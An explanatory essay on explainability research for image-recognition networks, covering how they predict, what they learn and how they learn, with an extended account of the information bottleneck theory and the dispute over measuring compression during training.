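# How deep vision networks learn, what they learn and how they predict: the goals of explainability research

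## The three questions and the networks they are asked of

Explainability research on deep vision networks is a branch of machine learning that tries to explain, in terms people can follow, how image-recognising programs come to work and why they produce their outputs. These programs are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with millions of adjustable numbers that a computer sets by working through a large collection of example images. Engineers write the general form of the function and the procedure for adjusting it, but nobody writes the rule by which a network tells a cow from a horse. That rule ends up spread across the numbers. Fong (2020), in *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks*, contrasted the study of networks with medicine, where researchers have limited access to a living body. Anyone with a copy of a network can read every number in it, and the difficulty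 is in interpreting them.

### What an image classifier is

An image classifier takes an image and returns a score for each label on a fixed list. The list has 1,000 labels for classifiers trained on ImageNet, the dataset most researchers use for object recognition. The classifier is written f(x; θ), where x is the image as a row of pixel values and θ is all the weights, the classifier's adjustable numbers.

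The function f is a chain of simpler functions called layers, each of which takes the output of the layer before it. Layers consist of neurons, and Fel (2024), in *Sparks of Explainability*, gives the standard definition of one:

σ(w · x + b)

The neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the results, adds a constant b, and applies a non-linear function σ to the total. A common choice for σ replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Without σ, the stack of layers would be equivalent to one weighted sum.

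A unit is one neuron or channel in a layer. Its activation is the number, or map of numbers, that it outputs for a given image. A layer's representation of an image consists of all its units' activations for that image.

Training sets the weights. It needs a set of images with correct labels and a loss function ℓ, which measures how far the network's output lies from the correct label. The aim is to make the average loss over the training images small, and the usual method is stochastic gradient descent. At each step the computer draws a small random batch of images, works out how the loss on that batch would change if each weight changed slightly, and shifts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

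θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η · Σ ∇ℓ( f(xᵢ; θ(t)), yᵢ )

Here yᵢ is the correct label of image xᵢ, the sum runs over the batch, ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights, and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The computer repeats this step many thousands of times. The formula doesn't refer to cows or any other animal, so the network can learn any cue that lowers the loss on the training images. Training doesn't guarantee that the cue also works on new images, but engineers can check whether it does.

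The two dominant families of vision network are convolutional networks and vision transformers. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, using the same weights at every position. A unit in an early layer therefore depends only on a small patch of the image, and later layers combine neighbouring patches into larger patterns. A vision transformer first cuts the image into patches. Its attention layers then compute, for every pair of patches, how much the content of one should contribute to the updated description of the other. The top-left corner can therefore affect the bottom-right corner within a single layer, but the amount of computation grows with the square of the number of patches. Both kinds of network are large. Fel gives 25 million weights for ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, and 632 million for the transformer ViT-H.

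### What each question holds fixed

People mean at least three different things when they ask how a network "works". The notation f(x; θ) helps to separate these questions because they differ in which of its parts may vary.

1. How does the network predict? The weights θ and the image x are both fixed. The thing to explain is a single output: why this network gave this photograph the label "cow".
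2. What has the network learned? The weights are fixed and the images vary. The thing to explain is the organisation of the finished function: which properties of images its units and layers encode, and which of those properties its outputs depend on.
3. How did the network learn it? The weights vary. The thing to explain is the path from the random starting values θ(0) to the final ones, and how that path depends on the data and on the training procedure.

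Researchers who study how a network made a single prediction often alter the image, for instance by blurring a region. They use the altered copies only for comparison, and are still explaining the output for the original photograph.

### A cow on a beach

In a well-known example from *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) submitted photographs of cows to ClarifAI, a commercial image-tagging service. For cows in a pasture, the service returned "cow", "pasture" and "grass", each with a confidence of 0.99. For a photograph taken on a beach, the top five tags were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". For another photograph by the sea, the service returned "mammal" but not "cow".

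The service may recognise cows by the grass behind them, but three photographs cannot establish this. The photographs may differ in more than the ground, and nobody tested the pasture photograph with the grass removed.

The measurements in the same work are much more solid, though they concern other animals. Beery and colleagues' dataset has 57,868 images from camera traps at 20 sites in the American Southwest. These cameras take a picture when something warm or moving passes, and they are fixed in place, so the background at each site hardly changes. The researchers trained a convolutional network on ten of the sites, then tested it on images from other days at those sites and from nine new sites. Excluding empty frames, the network misclassified 19.06% of the images from familiar sites and 41.04% of those from new ones. The overall mix of species was similar in the two groups, so a change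 in the animals probably doesn't explain the difference.

The background may explain part of the gap between familiar and new sites. When Beery and colleagues cropped each image to a box around the animal, which removes most of the scenery, the errors fell to 8.14% at familiar sites and 19.56% at new ones. The absolute gap halved, but the relative increase in error grew from 115% to 140%. A crop still contains some background, and lighting and camera type also change with the site. The experiment measures the failure very well but doesn't identify which cue inside the network causes it. It has also shaped later practice. According to *The iWildCam 2021 Competition Dataset* (2021), the yearly iWildCam recognition contests from 2018 on all kept the test cameras out of the training set. *WildIng* (2026) still uses the 2018 images to test whether recognition carries over from one region to another.

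If a network's "cow" score depended on grass, answering each of the three questions would take different work.

To find out how a network predicts, a researcher can take a photograph of a cow in a pasture that the network labels correctly, blur the grass, and check the new score for "cow". She then restores the grass and blurs the cow. If the score drops sharply in the first case but barely changes in the second, the prediction depended on the grass. An attribution map, which scores each pixel or region by its importance to one output, is meant to summarize many such comparisons in one picture. These results apply only to that photograph, since the same network might label a cow in a barn correctly because of its horns.

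To find out what the network has learned, she runs thousands of images through it and looks for a unit, or a combination of units, with high activation wherever there is grass, whatever animal is standing on it. Even if she finds one, the network may encode grass because it helps recognize golf courses, and the "cow" output may not depend on it at all. So she also switches the unit off (an ablation) and checks whether "cow" scores drop across many images.

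To study how the network learned to depend on grass, she can look at its training. If she saved copies of the weights along the way, she can test each copy on cows with and without grass and find when the two scores diverge. They may diverge early because green texture is an easy cue, and stay apart because relying on grass causes errors on too few training images. These scores show when the dependence began but leave the cause uncertain. To test the cause, she has to train the network again with cows on sand among the images and see whether it still comes to depend on grass.

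Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. An engineer may know for certain that a prediction depended on grass without knowing whether the network has also learned something about a cow's shape that it would use if the grass were missing.

### Who wants which answer

Fel starts from what people want explanations for, rather than from an abstract definition. He lists six purposes with an example of each, not all of which involve images. The examples suggest a pairing between the purposes and the three questions, but Fel does not make one himself.

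| Purpose | Fel's example | Question it mainly turns on |
|---|---|---|
| Building trust in predictions | Clinicians check which areas of a medical image influenced a diagnosis | How it predicts |
| Elucidating important aspects of the model | Engineers at SNCF, the French railway company, make sure that an autonomous train recognises stop signs and obstacles | What it learned |
| Meeting regulation and certification | A lender details how individual features influence credit scores | How it predicts; what it learned |
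| Uncovering biases | Developers find out whether a recruitment tool weighs demographic groups unfairly | What it learned |
| Anticipating failures | A manufacturer identifies the conditions that lead to equipment breakdowns | What it learned |
| Debugging models and improving training | Railway engineers trace misread sensor data and refine the data or the model | How it predicts; how it learned |

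Only debugging clearly requires an explanation of how a network learns, and even then an engineer can make some progress by trial and error. A clinician treating a patient does not need to know how the network learned its weights. This partly explains why so much of the field studies trained networks, whether or not they are also easier to study.

Fong sorts the motives differently, into scientific understanding, building users' trust, and learning from the machine, as chess and Go players do when they study games played by programs. The scientific motive applies equally to all three questions, because someone who wants to understand vision networks for their own sake has as much reason to study their training as their outputs.

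### Other ways to divide the field

The division into three questions is a convention, and the surveys divide the field differently. Fel's scheme, which he calls "simplistic", is similar to this one. It separates methods that explain individual predictions, methods that explain the model, and methods that explain through data. The data category only partly overlaps with the question of how a network learned. Its main tool, the influence function, estimates how the final weights would change if one training example counted for slightly more or less. This links the data to the final weights but can leave out what happened during training.

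Ras, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Deep Learning*, divide the goals of explanation into insight into training and generalisation, and insight into predictions. They observe that most explanations have the second goal. Yet they place mathematical work on how networks learn to generalise among "complementary" topics, which are only indirectly connected with explainability. How a technique is classified also depends on who classifies it. Activation maximization, also known as feature visualization, synthesises an image that makes a chosen unit in a trained network respond strongly. Fel classes this as explaining the model. Ras and colleagues class the same computation as giving insight into training and generalisation, because a practitioner who finds that the learned concepts look poor may decide to collect more labelled data.

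Others divide the field by technique. Akhtar (2023), in *A Survey of Explainable AI in Deep Visual Modeling*, distinguishes methods that build explainability into a network from post-hoc methods, which take the trained network as given and nearly always explain one input at a time. Fong separates external behaviour (how inputs relate to outputs) from internal representation, and adds tools for exploration. Palacio Bustamante (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Models for Computer Vision*, complains that the field lacks a standard terminology and focuses on single neurons and single inputs, while the global behaviour of networks remains poorly understood.

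Sorting by what stays fixed is useful because it makes clear what would count as an answer. Feature visualization, for example, clearly does not vary the weights, whereas an argument over whether it "explains training" would be hard to resolve.

### Evidence, and what makes an explanation faithful

Researchers bring several kinds of evidence to these questions, and each kind can rule out different things. Theorists derive results from stated assumptions, for example about mutual information (the number of bits that knowing one variable gives about another), and these results apply only to networks that meet the assumptions. Measurements of a real network, taken without changing it, can show that grass and the "cow" output occur together, but not that one causes the other. In controlled experiments, researchers create the situation themselves, for example by pasting every training cow onto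 grass and every training horse onto sand, so they know which false cue the network could use. In interventions, they change one part of a trained network and record what happens to the output. This is the most direct test of whether the output depends on that part, but a damaged network may behave in ways the intact one never does. Studies with people test whether those who receive an explanation do better at some task, such as predicting the network's next mistake. Audits examine systems already in use, where errors have real consequences and the correct explanation is usually unknown.

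All of these raise the question of faithfulness, which is how well an explanation matches what the network computes. People can find an explanation clear, sensible and convincing even when it is not faithful at all. Fong compares such explanations to the short, understandable reason an experienced doctor gives a patient for a treatment. The reason is meant to persuade the patient that the advice is wise, and it may or may not reflect the doctor's actual thinking. She adds that research aimed at winning trust needs particular care about faithfulness, because a company's interest in being trusted can conflict with giving an accurate account of its product.

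Researchers cannot judge an explanation just by asking users whether they like it. Ras and colleagues report a large gap between the perceived and actual usefulness of explanations. One of their examples is a study by Hase and Bansal (2020) of LIME, a method that approximates a network's behaviour near one input with a simpler model. On tabular data, LIME helped people predict a model's outputs, but people's ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones would help. Ras and colleagues also point out that in most cases there is no ground truth to compare an explanation with.

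Intuition can be badly wrong about which attribution map is faithful. For the grass-dependent network, the faithful map of the pasture photograph highlights the field. Most people shown this map and one that highlights the cow would presumably prefer the cow map and suspect the other of being broken.

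## Information theory as an account of learning

A network needs only part of the information in a photograph to tell a cow from a horse. It may need the outline of the head but not the weather or the position of each blade of grass. One ambitious theory of how networks learn holds that, during training, the layers gradually come to keep the information that bears on the label and drop the rest. To measure how much is kept and dropped, the theory uses information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948 to work out how many bits it takes to send a message over a noisy line.

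### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures uncertainty. If X takes each value x with probability p(x), its entropy in bits is

H(X) = − Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Shwartz-Ziv (2021), in *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, explains the entropy of X as roughly the smallest number of yes-or-no questions needed to determine the value of X. Four equally likely images have an entropy of 2 bits, because two questions are enough to identify one of them. An outcome that is certain has an entropy of zero.

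Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Here H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. Suppose two of the four images show cows and two show horses. Learning that the label is "cow" leaves two possible images, which is 1 bit of uncertainty, so the label and the image share 2 − 1 = 1 bit. Mutual information is symmetric, so I(X;Y) = I(Y;X), and it is zero only when the two variables are independent. Reversible changes to either variable do not change it. For example, a photographic negative and its print contain the same information about the scene, because each can be converted into the other.

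The layers of a network form a chain that starts from the label Y and the image X:

Y → X → T₁ → T₂ → … → T_L

T₁ is the representation in the first layer, T₂ the one in the second, and so on. Each item depends on the earlier ones only through the item just before it. For every chain of this kind the data processing inequality holds, which means that processing can lose information about the source but never add any:

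H(X) ≥ I(X;T₁) ≥ I(X;T₂) ≥ …

I(X;Y) ≥ I(T₁;Y) ≥ I(T₂;Y) ≥ …

If the first layer responds identically to a particular cow image and a particular horse image, no later layer can distinguish them. The information plane plots each layer by I(X;T), its information about the image, and I(T;Y), its information about the label.

### The bottleneck objective

In 1999 Tishby, Pereira and Bialek introduced the information bottleneck, a criterion for a good summary T of an input X. (Witsenhausen and Wyner had posed the same mathematical problem in 1975 for another purpose, according to Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020), in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*.) The best T is the one that minimises

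I(X;T) − β I(T;Y)

The first term measures how many bits T retains about the image, so it is small when T discards detail. The second measures how many bits T has about the label, and the minus sign means that more of these bits lower the total. The positive number β sets the weight of label information relative to image information. With β = 2, it is worth storing up to two bits about the image to gain one bit about the label.

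As an example, the table gives four possible representations of the four images and the value of the objective for each at β = 2, where lower is better.

| Representation T | I(X;T) | I(T;Y) | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps all four images apart | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Merges the two cows, and merges the two horses | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Merges each cow with a horse | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Gives the same output for every image | 0 | 0 | 0 |

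Merging the images within each class gives the lowest value, which is the best. Merging each cow with a horse compresses the input just as much but removes all information about the label, so it gives the worst value. For a general β, the values are 2 − β for keeping the images apart, 1 − β for merging within classes, 1 for merging each cow with a horse, and 0 for a constant output. Merging within classes is therefore better than keeping the images apart for any β, and better than the constant output whenever β is above 1.

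In larger problems, T may be partly random. The best solution assigns image x to code t with a probability proportional to p(t) · exp(−β D), where D measures how far the label probabilities for the image differ from those for the code. Images that predict the same label end up sharing a code, and a larger β makes the assignment less random.

### The claim about training

Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015), in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, proposed to judge every layer of a network by this criterion. They did not claim that ordinary training finds the best trade-off, and they hoped for new training methods that would come closer to it. Their reason for wanting compression was a bound that Shamir, Sabato and Tishby had proved earlier. Suppose T can take K different values, there are C labels, and the training set has n examples. The information about the label that T appears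 to have in the training set can then differ from the true amount by at most something of the order of

K · C / √n

K is about 2 to the power I(X;T), so the bound loosens very quickly as a layer retains more of the image. If a layer retains 20 bits, K is about a million. With two labels, and leaving constants aside, the bound drops below one bit only when n exceeds about four trillion images. Each additional bit retained quadruples the number of images needed.

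Tishby and Zaslavsky concluded that compression is "necessary for generalization", meaning good performance on new images. This is more than the bound supports. The bound limits how badly a compressed layer can perform and gives almost no guarantee for an uncompressed one, which may still perform well.

Schwartz-Ziv (the Shwartz-Ziv of the 2021 thesis) and Tishby (2017) went much further in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, claiming that stochastic gradient descent carries out the compression by itself. From experiments on small networks with artificial data, they inferred that training has a short fitting phase, in which the layers gain information about the label, followed by a much longer compression phase, in which they lose information about the input.

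The loss function does not reward compression, so Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby attribute the second phase to noise in the gradient. Each step uses a random batch, so its gradient combines a direction shared by all batches with an error specific to that batch. Early on, the shared direction dominates and the loss falls fast. Once the network fits most of the training images, the shared part shrinks to almost nothing and the errors dominate. The weights then move at random, like a particle in a liquid, but stay where the loss is low. Given enough time, this random walk spreads over all the weight settings that keep the loss low. On this account, H(X|T), the uncertainty about the image given a layer's activations, also rises as far as the low loss permits. Because the data fix H(X), I(X;T) = H(X) − H(X|T) must fall.

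The same picture suggests why depth might help. The time random spreading takes grows exponentially with the amount of compression. In suitable units, one layer that has to compress by 9 needs about e⁹, or 8,100, steps. Three layers that each compress the previous layer's output by 3 need about 3e³, or 60, steps in total.

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that as the weights spread out, a layer's output leaves more uncertainty about the image. These are different quantities, and a rise in one does not obviously produce a rise in the other. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy point out that the 2017 paper does not rigorously derive this step. Shwartz-Ziv's thesis restates the two phases and adds a bound relating the amount of compression to the time it takes.

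Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby believe that deep networks overfit so little largely because of the compression phase. In their own experiments, however, the compression phase also removed information about the label when there were very few training examples. They present the two phases as a general property of training but say others should verify this on larger problems.

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby also infer that attempts to interpret single neurons can be meaningless, because reversible changes to a layer don't change its mutual information, so very many different networks occupy the same point on the information plane. This doesn't follow, because even if many arrangements of units work equally well, the units in any one of them may still have a role that people can describe.

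### Infinite or constant information

The most basic objection is that I(X;T) may be unable to fall. For example, suppose a layer has a single unit that outputs tanh(wX), where X can be any real number between 0 and 1. Because tanh always increases, the output determines X exactly for any nonzero weight w. An exact real number takes infinitely many bits to specify, so I(X;T) is infinite before, during and after training.

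Amjad and Geiger (2018), in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*, proved that I(X;T) is infinite in whole networks for almost every choice of weights. Their theorem assumes a deterministic network, which always gives the same output for the same input, and an input whose distribution is at least partly continuous. It covers common smooth activation functions, such as tanh and the sigmoid, as well as leaky ReLU. The result holds even when the layers are narrow, because a few real numbers can hold any amount of detail in their later decimal places. The theorem does not cover ordinary ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and so can map a whole range of inputs to one value.

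Digital photographs have a finite number of possible pixel values, and every training set is finite, so in practice the information is finite too, but it is then usually constant. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld et al., 2018) explains that with strictly increasing activation functions, two different images almost always produce different activations, however small the difference. The layer's output then identifies the image, and I(X;T) equals H(X). For the 4,096 input patterns in the 2017 experiments, this is 12 bits in every layer and throughout training. The two cows in the example above would count as fully separate even if their activations differed only in the tenth decimal place.

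Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby rounded each activation into one of 30 bins before calculating the information, so the quantity that fell in their experiments wasn't I(X;T). Goldfeld and colleagues argue that the rounded quantity measures how tightly images of the same class cluster together.

Even if I(X;T) were finite and changing, it would not capture much of what makes a representation useful. Amjad and Geiger compare pairs of small networks that have identical values for both terms of the objective. In one pair, the first network places the two classes on opposite sides of a threshold, while the second interleaves them, so that only a more elaborate rule can separate them. In another pair, both networks separate the training data perfectly, but a little input noise makes one of them fail. Mutual information depends on whether the label can be recovered in principle, but not on how hard it is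 to recover. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby acknowledge that, for deterministic rules, mutual information cannot distinguish a simple rule from an almost random one, and they restrict their analysis to labels with some randomness.

### When the image determines the label

In most image datasets, each photograph occurs once and has one label, so the label is a function of the image. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, show that the information bottleneck's trade-off between compression and prediction then largely disappears.

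The bottleneck curve gives the highest possible I(T;Y) for each value of I(X;T). When labels are noisy, the curve bends steadily, and each β corresponds to a different point on it. When the image determines the label, the curve consists of two straight segments. In the four-image example, it rises from (0, 0) to (1, 1), gaining one bit about the label for each bit about the image, and then runs flat to (2, 1). The corner at (1, 1) is the representation that merges the images within each class, and every β above 1 gives this same solution.

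The corner is also less interesting than it looks, because a T that only copies the label sits there. A first layer that already output "cow" or "horse" would be perfect by the bottleneck criterion. The criterion doesn't measure whether a network computes edges, textures or body parts, as it might on the way to the answer. The points on the slope have equally trivial solutions, such as a code that copies the label with some probability and otherwise gives a fixed output.

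If a network makes few errors, its last layer contains nearly all the available information about the label, and by the data processing inequality every earlier layer must contain at least as much. The layers can then differ in how much they compress the input, but hardly at all in how well they predict the label. This conflicts with the idea in the 2017 paper that successive layers settle at different trade-offs between compression and prediction.

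The results of Kolchinsky and colleagues presumably also apply to Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby's experiment, even though its labels were noisy. Kolchinsky and colleagues prove that their results hold approximately when the label is nearly a function of the image. The noise in the experiment was slight, since the input had about 0.99 bits of information about a label whose entropy was about 1 bit.

### Noise, weights and bounds

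The usual way to avoid infinite information is to add noise. Goldfeld and colleagues add a small random number to the output of every hidden unit, during both training and use. Activations closer together than the noise become indistinguishable, so I(X;T) is finite and depends on the weights. It is roughly the logarithm of the number of clusters that remain distinguishable.

Suppose a single noisy unit represents the four images and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. If the cows sit at 0.9 and 0.3 and the horses at −0.3 and −0.9, the unit's output distinguishes all four images and carries close to 2 bits of information about which one was shown. If training moves the cows to 0.50 and 0.51 and the horses to −0.50 and −0.51, the noise makes the two images in each pair nearly indistinguishable, and the information drops to about 1 bit. Compression in this sense is the geometric clustering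 of images that share a label.

A noisy network is a reasonable substitute for an ordinary one if the noise is small. Goldfeld and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The networks made 50 validation errors on average without noise, 51 with noise of 0.1, and about 2,200 with noise of 0.5. But adding noise makes the value of I(X;T) depend on a noise level that the researcher picks. The number of samples needed to estimate it accurately also grows exponentially with the number of units in the layer, which is a serious obstacle for large vision networks. Finally, adding noise doesn't address the results of Kolchinsky and colleagues, which apply even when T is random.

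Networks deliberately trained with a version of the objective have generalised better than comparable networks and resisted adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to cause a mistake. Supporters can cite these results, but Amjad and Geiger attribute them to the changes that engineers make to get the objective to work at all, such as adding noise or replacing mutual information with a better-behaved quantity. Even if the objective itself were responsible, that would not show that ordinary training creates a bottleneck.

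Achille and Soatto instead measure the information in the weights. They treat the trained weights θ as random and ask how many bits they hold about the training set D, written I(D;θ). If someone assigned one of two labels to each of 10,000 images by coin toss, a network that reproduces every label must hold at least 10,000 bits about that dataset, because the coin tosses have no shorter description. A network that has found a real difference between cows and horses can fit just as many labels with far fewer bits. This quantity seems more relevant to how a network learned than the information a layer retains about one picture, because it measures what training leaves in the weights. It also requires noise, because if training were an exact function of the data, the weights could encode the dataset in their last decimal places. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy list noise in the weights among the ways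 to keep such quantities meaningful.

The theory assumed a link between compression and generalisation, but in 2020 Goldfeld and Polyanskiy knew of no rigorous connection between I(X;T), as researchers had measured it, and the error on new images. Experiments had also found networks that compress without generalising, and vice versa. Shwartz-Ziv reports that compressing the input contributed to generalisation in infinite collections of infinitely wide networks, where the relevant quantities can be computed. In *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023) then proved more generally that limiting the unnecessary information in hidden layers is one way to control the gap between training and test error. It is neither the only way nor a necessary one, which weakens the case for compression as the explanation of why deep networks work.

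### The approach in 2026

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) surveys attempts to explain training mathematically and promotes its authors' own programme. It identifies five bodies of work that they think point towards a theory, including networks simple enough to solve exactly and empirical laws for how performance changes with scale. They place the information-theoretic approach outside these five, among several neighbouring perspectives that they regard as complementary to their own.

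Standard mutual information counts a bit whether or not any practical procedure could extract it, so a tidy representation and a scrambled one can score the same. Newer versions of information theory, including work by Finzi and colleagues from 2026, take computation into account. A measure that counted only the bits a limited computer could extract could in principle give the two representations different scores.

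Simon and colleagues call the view of learning as compression insightful and expect some picture of this kind to hold, but they find the mechanism missing. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had proposed gradient noise as the mechanism. Nine years later, Simon and colleagues list as open questions how a network's architecture and training carry out the compression and what makes it succeed or fail.

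## Measurements of information during training

The evidence for a compression phase came from one small experiment by Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby. Researchers have argued since about whether the network's layers lost information during training or only seemed to because of how Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby measured it.

### The 2017 experiment

Each input was a string of 12 binary digits, and a symmetric mathematical rule gave it one of two labels. Only 4,096 such strings exist, so the network could process all of them at any point in training. The networks had up to seven layers, which narrowed from 12 units to 2, and each unit received the output of the entire previous layer. The activation function was tanh, which maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. To measure information, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby sorted each unit's output into 30 equal bins.

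Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained 50 networks, each from different random weights and on a different random 85% of the inputs. The fitting phase lasted a few hundred epochs (passes through the training data) and the compression phase several thousand. Compression began at about epoch 350, when the differences in gradient between batches began to outweigh the average gradient. Shwartz-Ziv reports in his thesis that when they varied the batch size, the start of compression and this change in the gradients shifted together. That is their most direct evidence that gradient noise causes compression, although both events may result from the error levelling off.

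They repeated the measurement with a second artificial rule and saw the same two phases. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, they measured only the gradients and inferred that compression should occur there too.

### ReLU units and the effect of bins

In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2019), an update of their 2018 conference paper, Saxe, Bansal and colleagues ran the original code and obtained the same two phases. They then replaced tanh with ReLU, which is more common in practice, and the compression phase disappeared. Information about the input rose in every ReLU layer throughout training. Because ReLU outputs have no upper limit, the researchers used 100 bins between the smallest and largest activations over the whole of training.

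They also trained larger networks on MNIST, with one layer of 1,024 units followed by three of 20. For these networks they used a kernel density estimator, which treats each activation as if it had a little random noise added. The tanh layers compressed, but the ReLU layers did not.

To find out why, Saxe and colleagues analysed a single unit with output tanh(wX), where X is a random number from a standard bell curve. If pᵢ is the probability that the output lands in bin i, the measured information about the input is

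I(X;T) = − Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

With 30 bins this can't exceed log₂ 30, or 4.9 bits, which it reaches when all bins are equally likely. Training usually starts from small weights and makes them grow. The formula gives these values as w increases:

| Weight w | Share of outputs in the two end bins | Measured information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 2.6 |
| 1 | 9% | 4.9 |
| 10 | 87% | 2.0 |
| 100 | 99% | 1.2 |

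At first the outputs cluster around zero, then they spread over all the bins, and finally they collect near −1 and 1. By then the bin number reveals little more than the sign of X, which is 1 bit. But the unit itself has lost no information. With w = 10, the inputs 0.5 and 1 give different outputs, about 0.99991 and 0.999999996, that both fall in the top bin. In a layer of three tanh units, the same effect could reduce the measured information from as much as 12 bits, the maximum for 4,096 inputs, to about 3.

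For a ReLU unit, the measured information keeps growing as the weights grow. Half the inputs are negative and give zero, while larger weights spread the other half over more bins of the same width. This growth depends on the bins as much as the fall for tanh does, so the ReLU curves are no better a record of what the network retained.

Saxe and colleagues confirmed that the units in their tanh networks moved towards −1 and 1 during training, so saturation is a good explanation of the 2017 curves. The curves are still meaningful, because outputs that pile up at two values have moved closer together.

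### Compression without noise, and generalisation without compression

If noise in the gradient causes compression, removing the noise should prevent it. Saxe and colleagues removed this noise by computing each gradient on the whole training set, but the tanh networks compressed about as much as before. The change in the gradients that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had linked to compression also occurred in networks that did not compress, including linear ones and some trained on MNIST. These results are strong evidence against the proposed mechanism, at least for small networks.

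The evidence on generalisation comes partly from linear networks, which have no activation function. If researchers assume a fixed amount of noise, they can calculate the information in such a network exactly, which avoids disputes about estimators. The networks learned to imitate another linear network from examples. One did well on new examples, another overfitted badly, and neither compressed. Tanh networks trained on most of the inputs compressed and generalised, while those trained on 30% of them compressed and overfitted. Compression was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for generalisation in these experiments, though it might still help in some settings.

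A network must ignore useless inputs to perform well. Saxe and colleagues tested this on a linear network with 30 inputs that affected the answer and 70 that contributed only noise. The network's information about the 70 useless inputs rose at first and then fell, while its total information about the input, I(X;T), did not fall. The network discarded information about the useless inputs while it was fitting the data, not in a separate phase. An image classifier could likewise discard information about the weather in a photograph without any drop in I(X;T).

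### The reply

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied on the public forum OpenReview in 2017, while the conference paper was still under review. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, quote the reply, titled "Data falsifying the claims of this ICLR submission all together". In it, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby accused the critics of not knowing how to estimate mutual information and presented a ReLU network that went through both phases. Saxe and colleagues responded with two more estimators and still found no compression phase in their own ReLU networks. Noshad and colleagues later applied a new estimator to the ReLU network that Saxe and colleagues had offered as a counterexample and saw both phases.

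Shwartz-Ziv gives a fuller answer in his thesis. His main objection is that Saxe and colleagues used a single range of bins for all layers and epochs, although activations differ greatly in size between layers and grow during training. This criticism is fair because, if the largest activation at the end of training sets the range, the small activations at the beginning fall into the first few bins, and the measured information can rise simply because the activations grow.

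Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019), in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, used estimators that adjust to the size of the activations. According to Shwartz-Ziv's summary, they sometimes observed compression in networks whose units don't saturate, depending on the random starting weights. Compression was strong when they penalised large weights during training. Networks whose last layer compressed more also tended to be more accurate on new data. This is the best support in the dispute for a link between compression and generalisation, though it is a correlation.

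An adjustable range is also an arbitrary choice, because the network has no bins and so gives no basis for choosing one range over another. The bins change width during training, so the measured information can fall because activations have clustered relative to their overall spread, even if they have moved further apart in absolute terms.

### Networks that do their own rounding

One solution is to build the rounding or noise into the network, as Goldfeld and colleagues did with noise. In their networks, I(X;T) fell during training only in some cases, but it always tracked how tightly the activations of same-class inputs clustered. Such clusters also formed in ordinary networks without noise. The researchers' estimator has a proven limit on its error, but guaranteeing an error of about 10% for one set of curves would have required four billion samples. They used four million, after checking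 that more made no difference.

Lorenzen and colleagues instead trained networks that round each activation to one of 256 values. Each layer passes on the rounded values, so later layers cannot use anything the rounding removes. The information is then finite, and the researchers can calculate it exactly.

They applied this to the 12-digit task, with 50 runs for each activation function. With tanh, the last hidden layer and the output layer compressed, while the earlier layers kept nearly all their information throughout training. With ReLU, only the output layer compressed. The ReLU result supports the finding of Saxe and colleagues, but the tanh result means that the compression in the last hidden layer was not just an artefact of binning.

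In the same study, Lorenzen and colleagues estimated information in ordinary networks using 30, 100 and 256 bins. With 30 bins, some ReLU layers appeared to contain more information about the label than the layers before them. The data processing inequality rules this out, so those estimates were wrong.

Their results on MNIST are more relevant to vision. They trained a ReLU network whose hidden layers narrowed from 16 units to 2. It showed small compression phases around epoch 1,500, but classified only about 90% of the digits correctly. Networks with wider layers exceeded 95%, and their measured information stayed at its maximum throughout training. The same happened in a convolutional network. This is probably because layers of ordinary width have more than enough possible states to give every image its own, even after heavy rounding. Two units with 256 values each have 65,536 possible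 states, fewer than the 70,000 images in MNIST, but three units have almost 17 million.

*Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) studies the extreme case of rounding, in which activations have only two possible values. It covers only toy problems and layers with enough samples for a reliable estimate. It argues that many published analyses are unreliable even on whether a compression phase exists.

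### What the estimates measure

Geiger (2020) reviewed 20 studies in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*. From his table, Lorenzen and colleagues counted six that observed compression, five that did not, and nine with mixed results. Shwartz-Ziv was an author on one of the five that did not observe compression.

Geiger attributes the disagreement to geometry. Suppose a layer maps 512 images from four equally common classes to four separate clusters of points. The estimate of I(X;T) then depends on the bin width, even though the layer itself has not changed. If the bins are much smaller than the gaps between points, every image gets its own bin and the estimate is 9 bits. If each bin holds one cluster, the estimate is 2 bits, and if a single bin covers everything, it is zero. The amount of noise has a similar effect in estimators that add noise.

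Geiger concludes that a fall in these estimates usually means that activations have shrunk or clustered. He considers the evidence against a causal link between compression and generalisation more convincing than the evidence for one. If he is right about the geometry, it would make sense to measure clustering directly, which is easier and doesn't need a disputed estimate of information.

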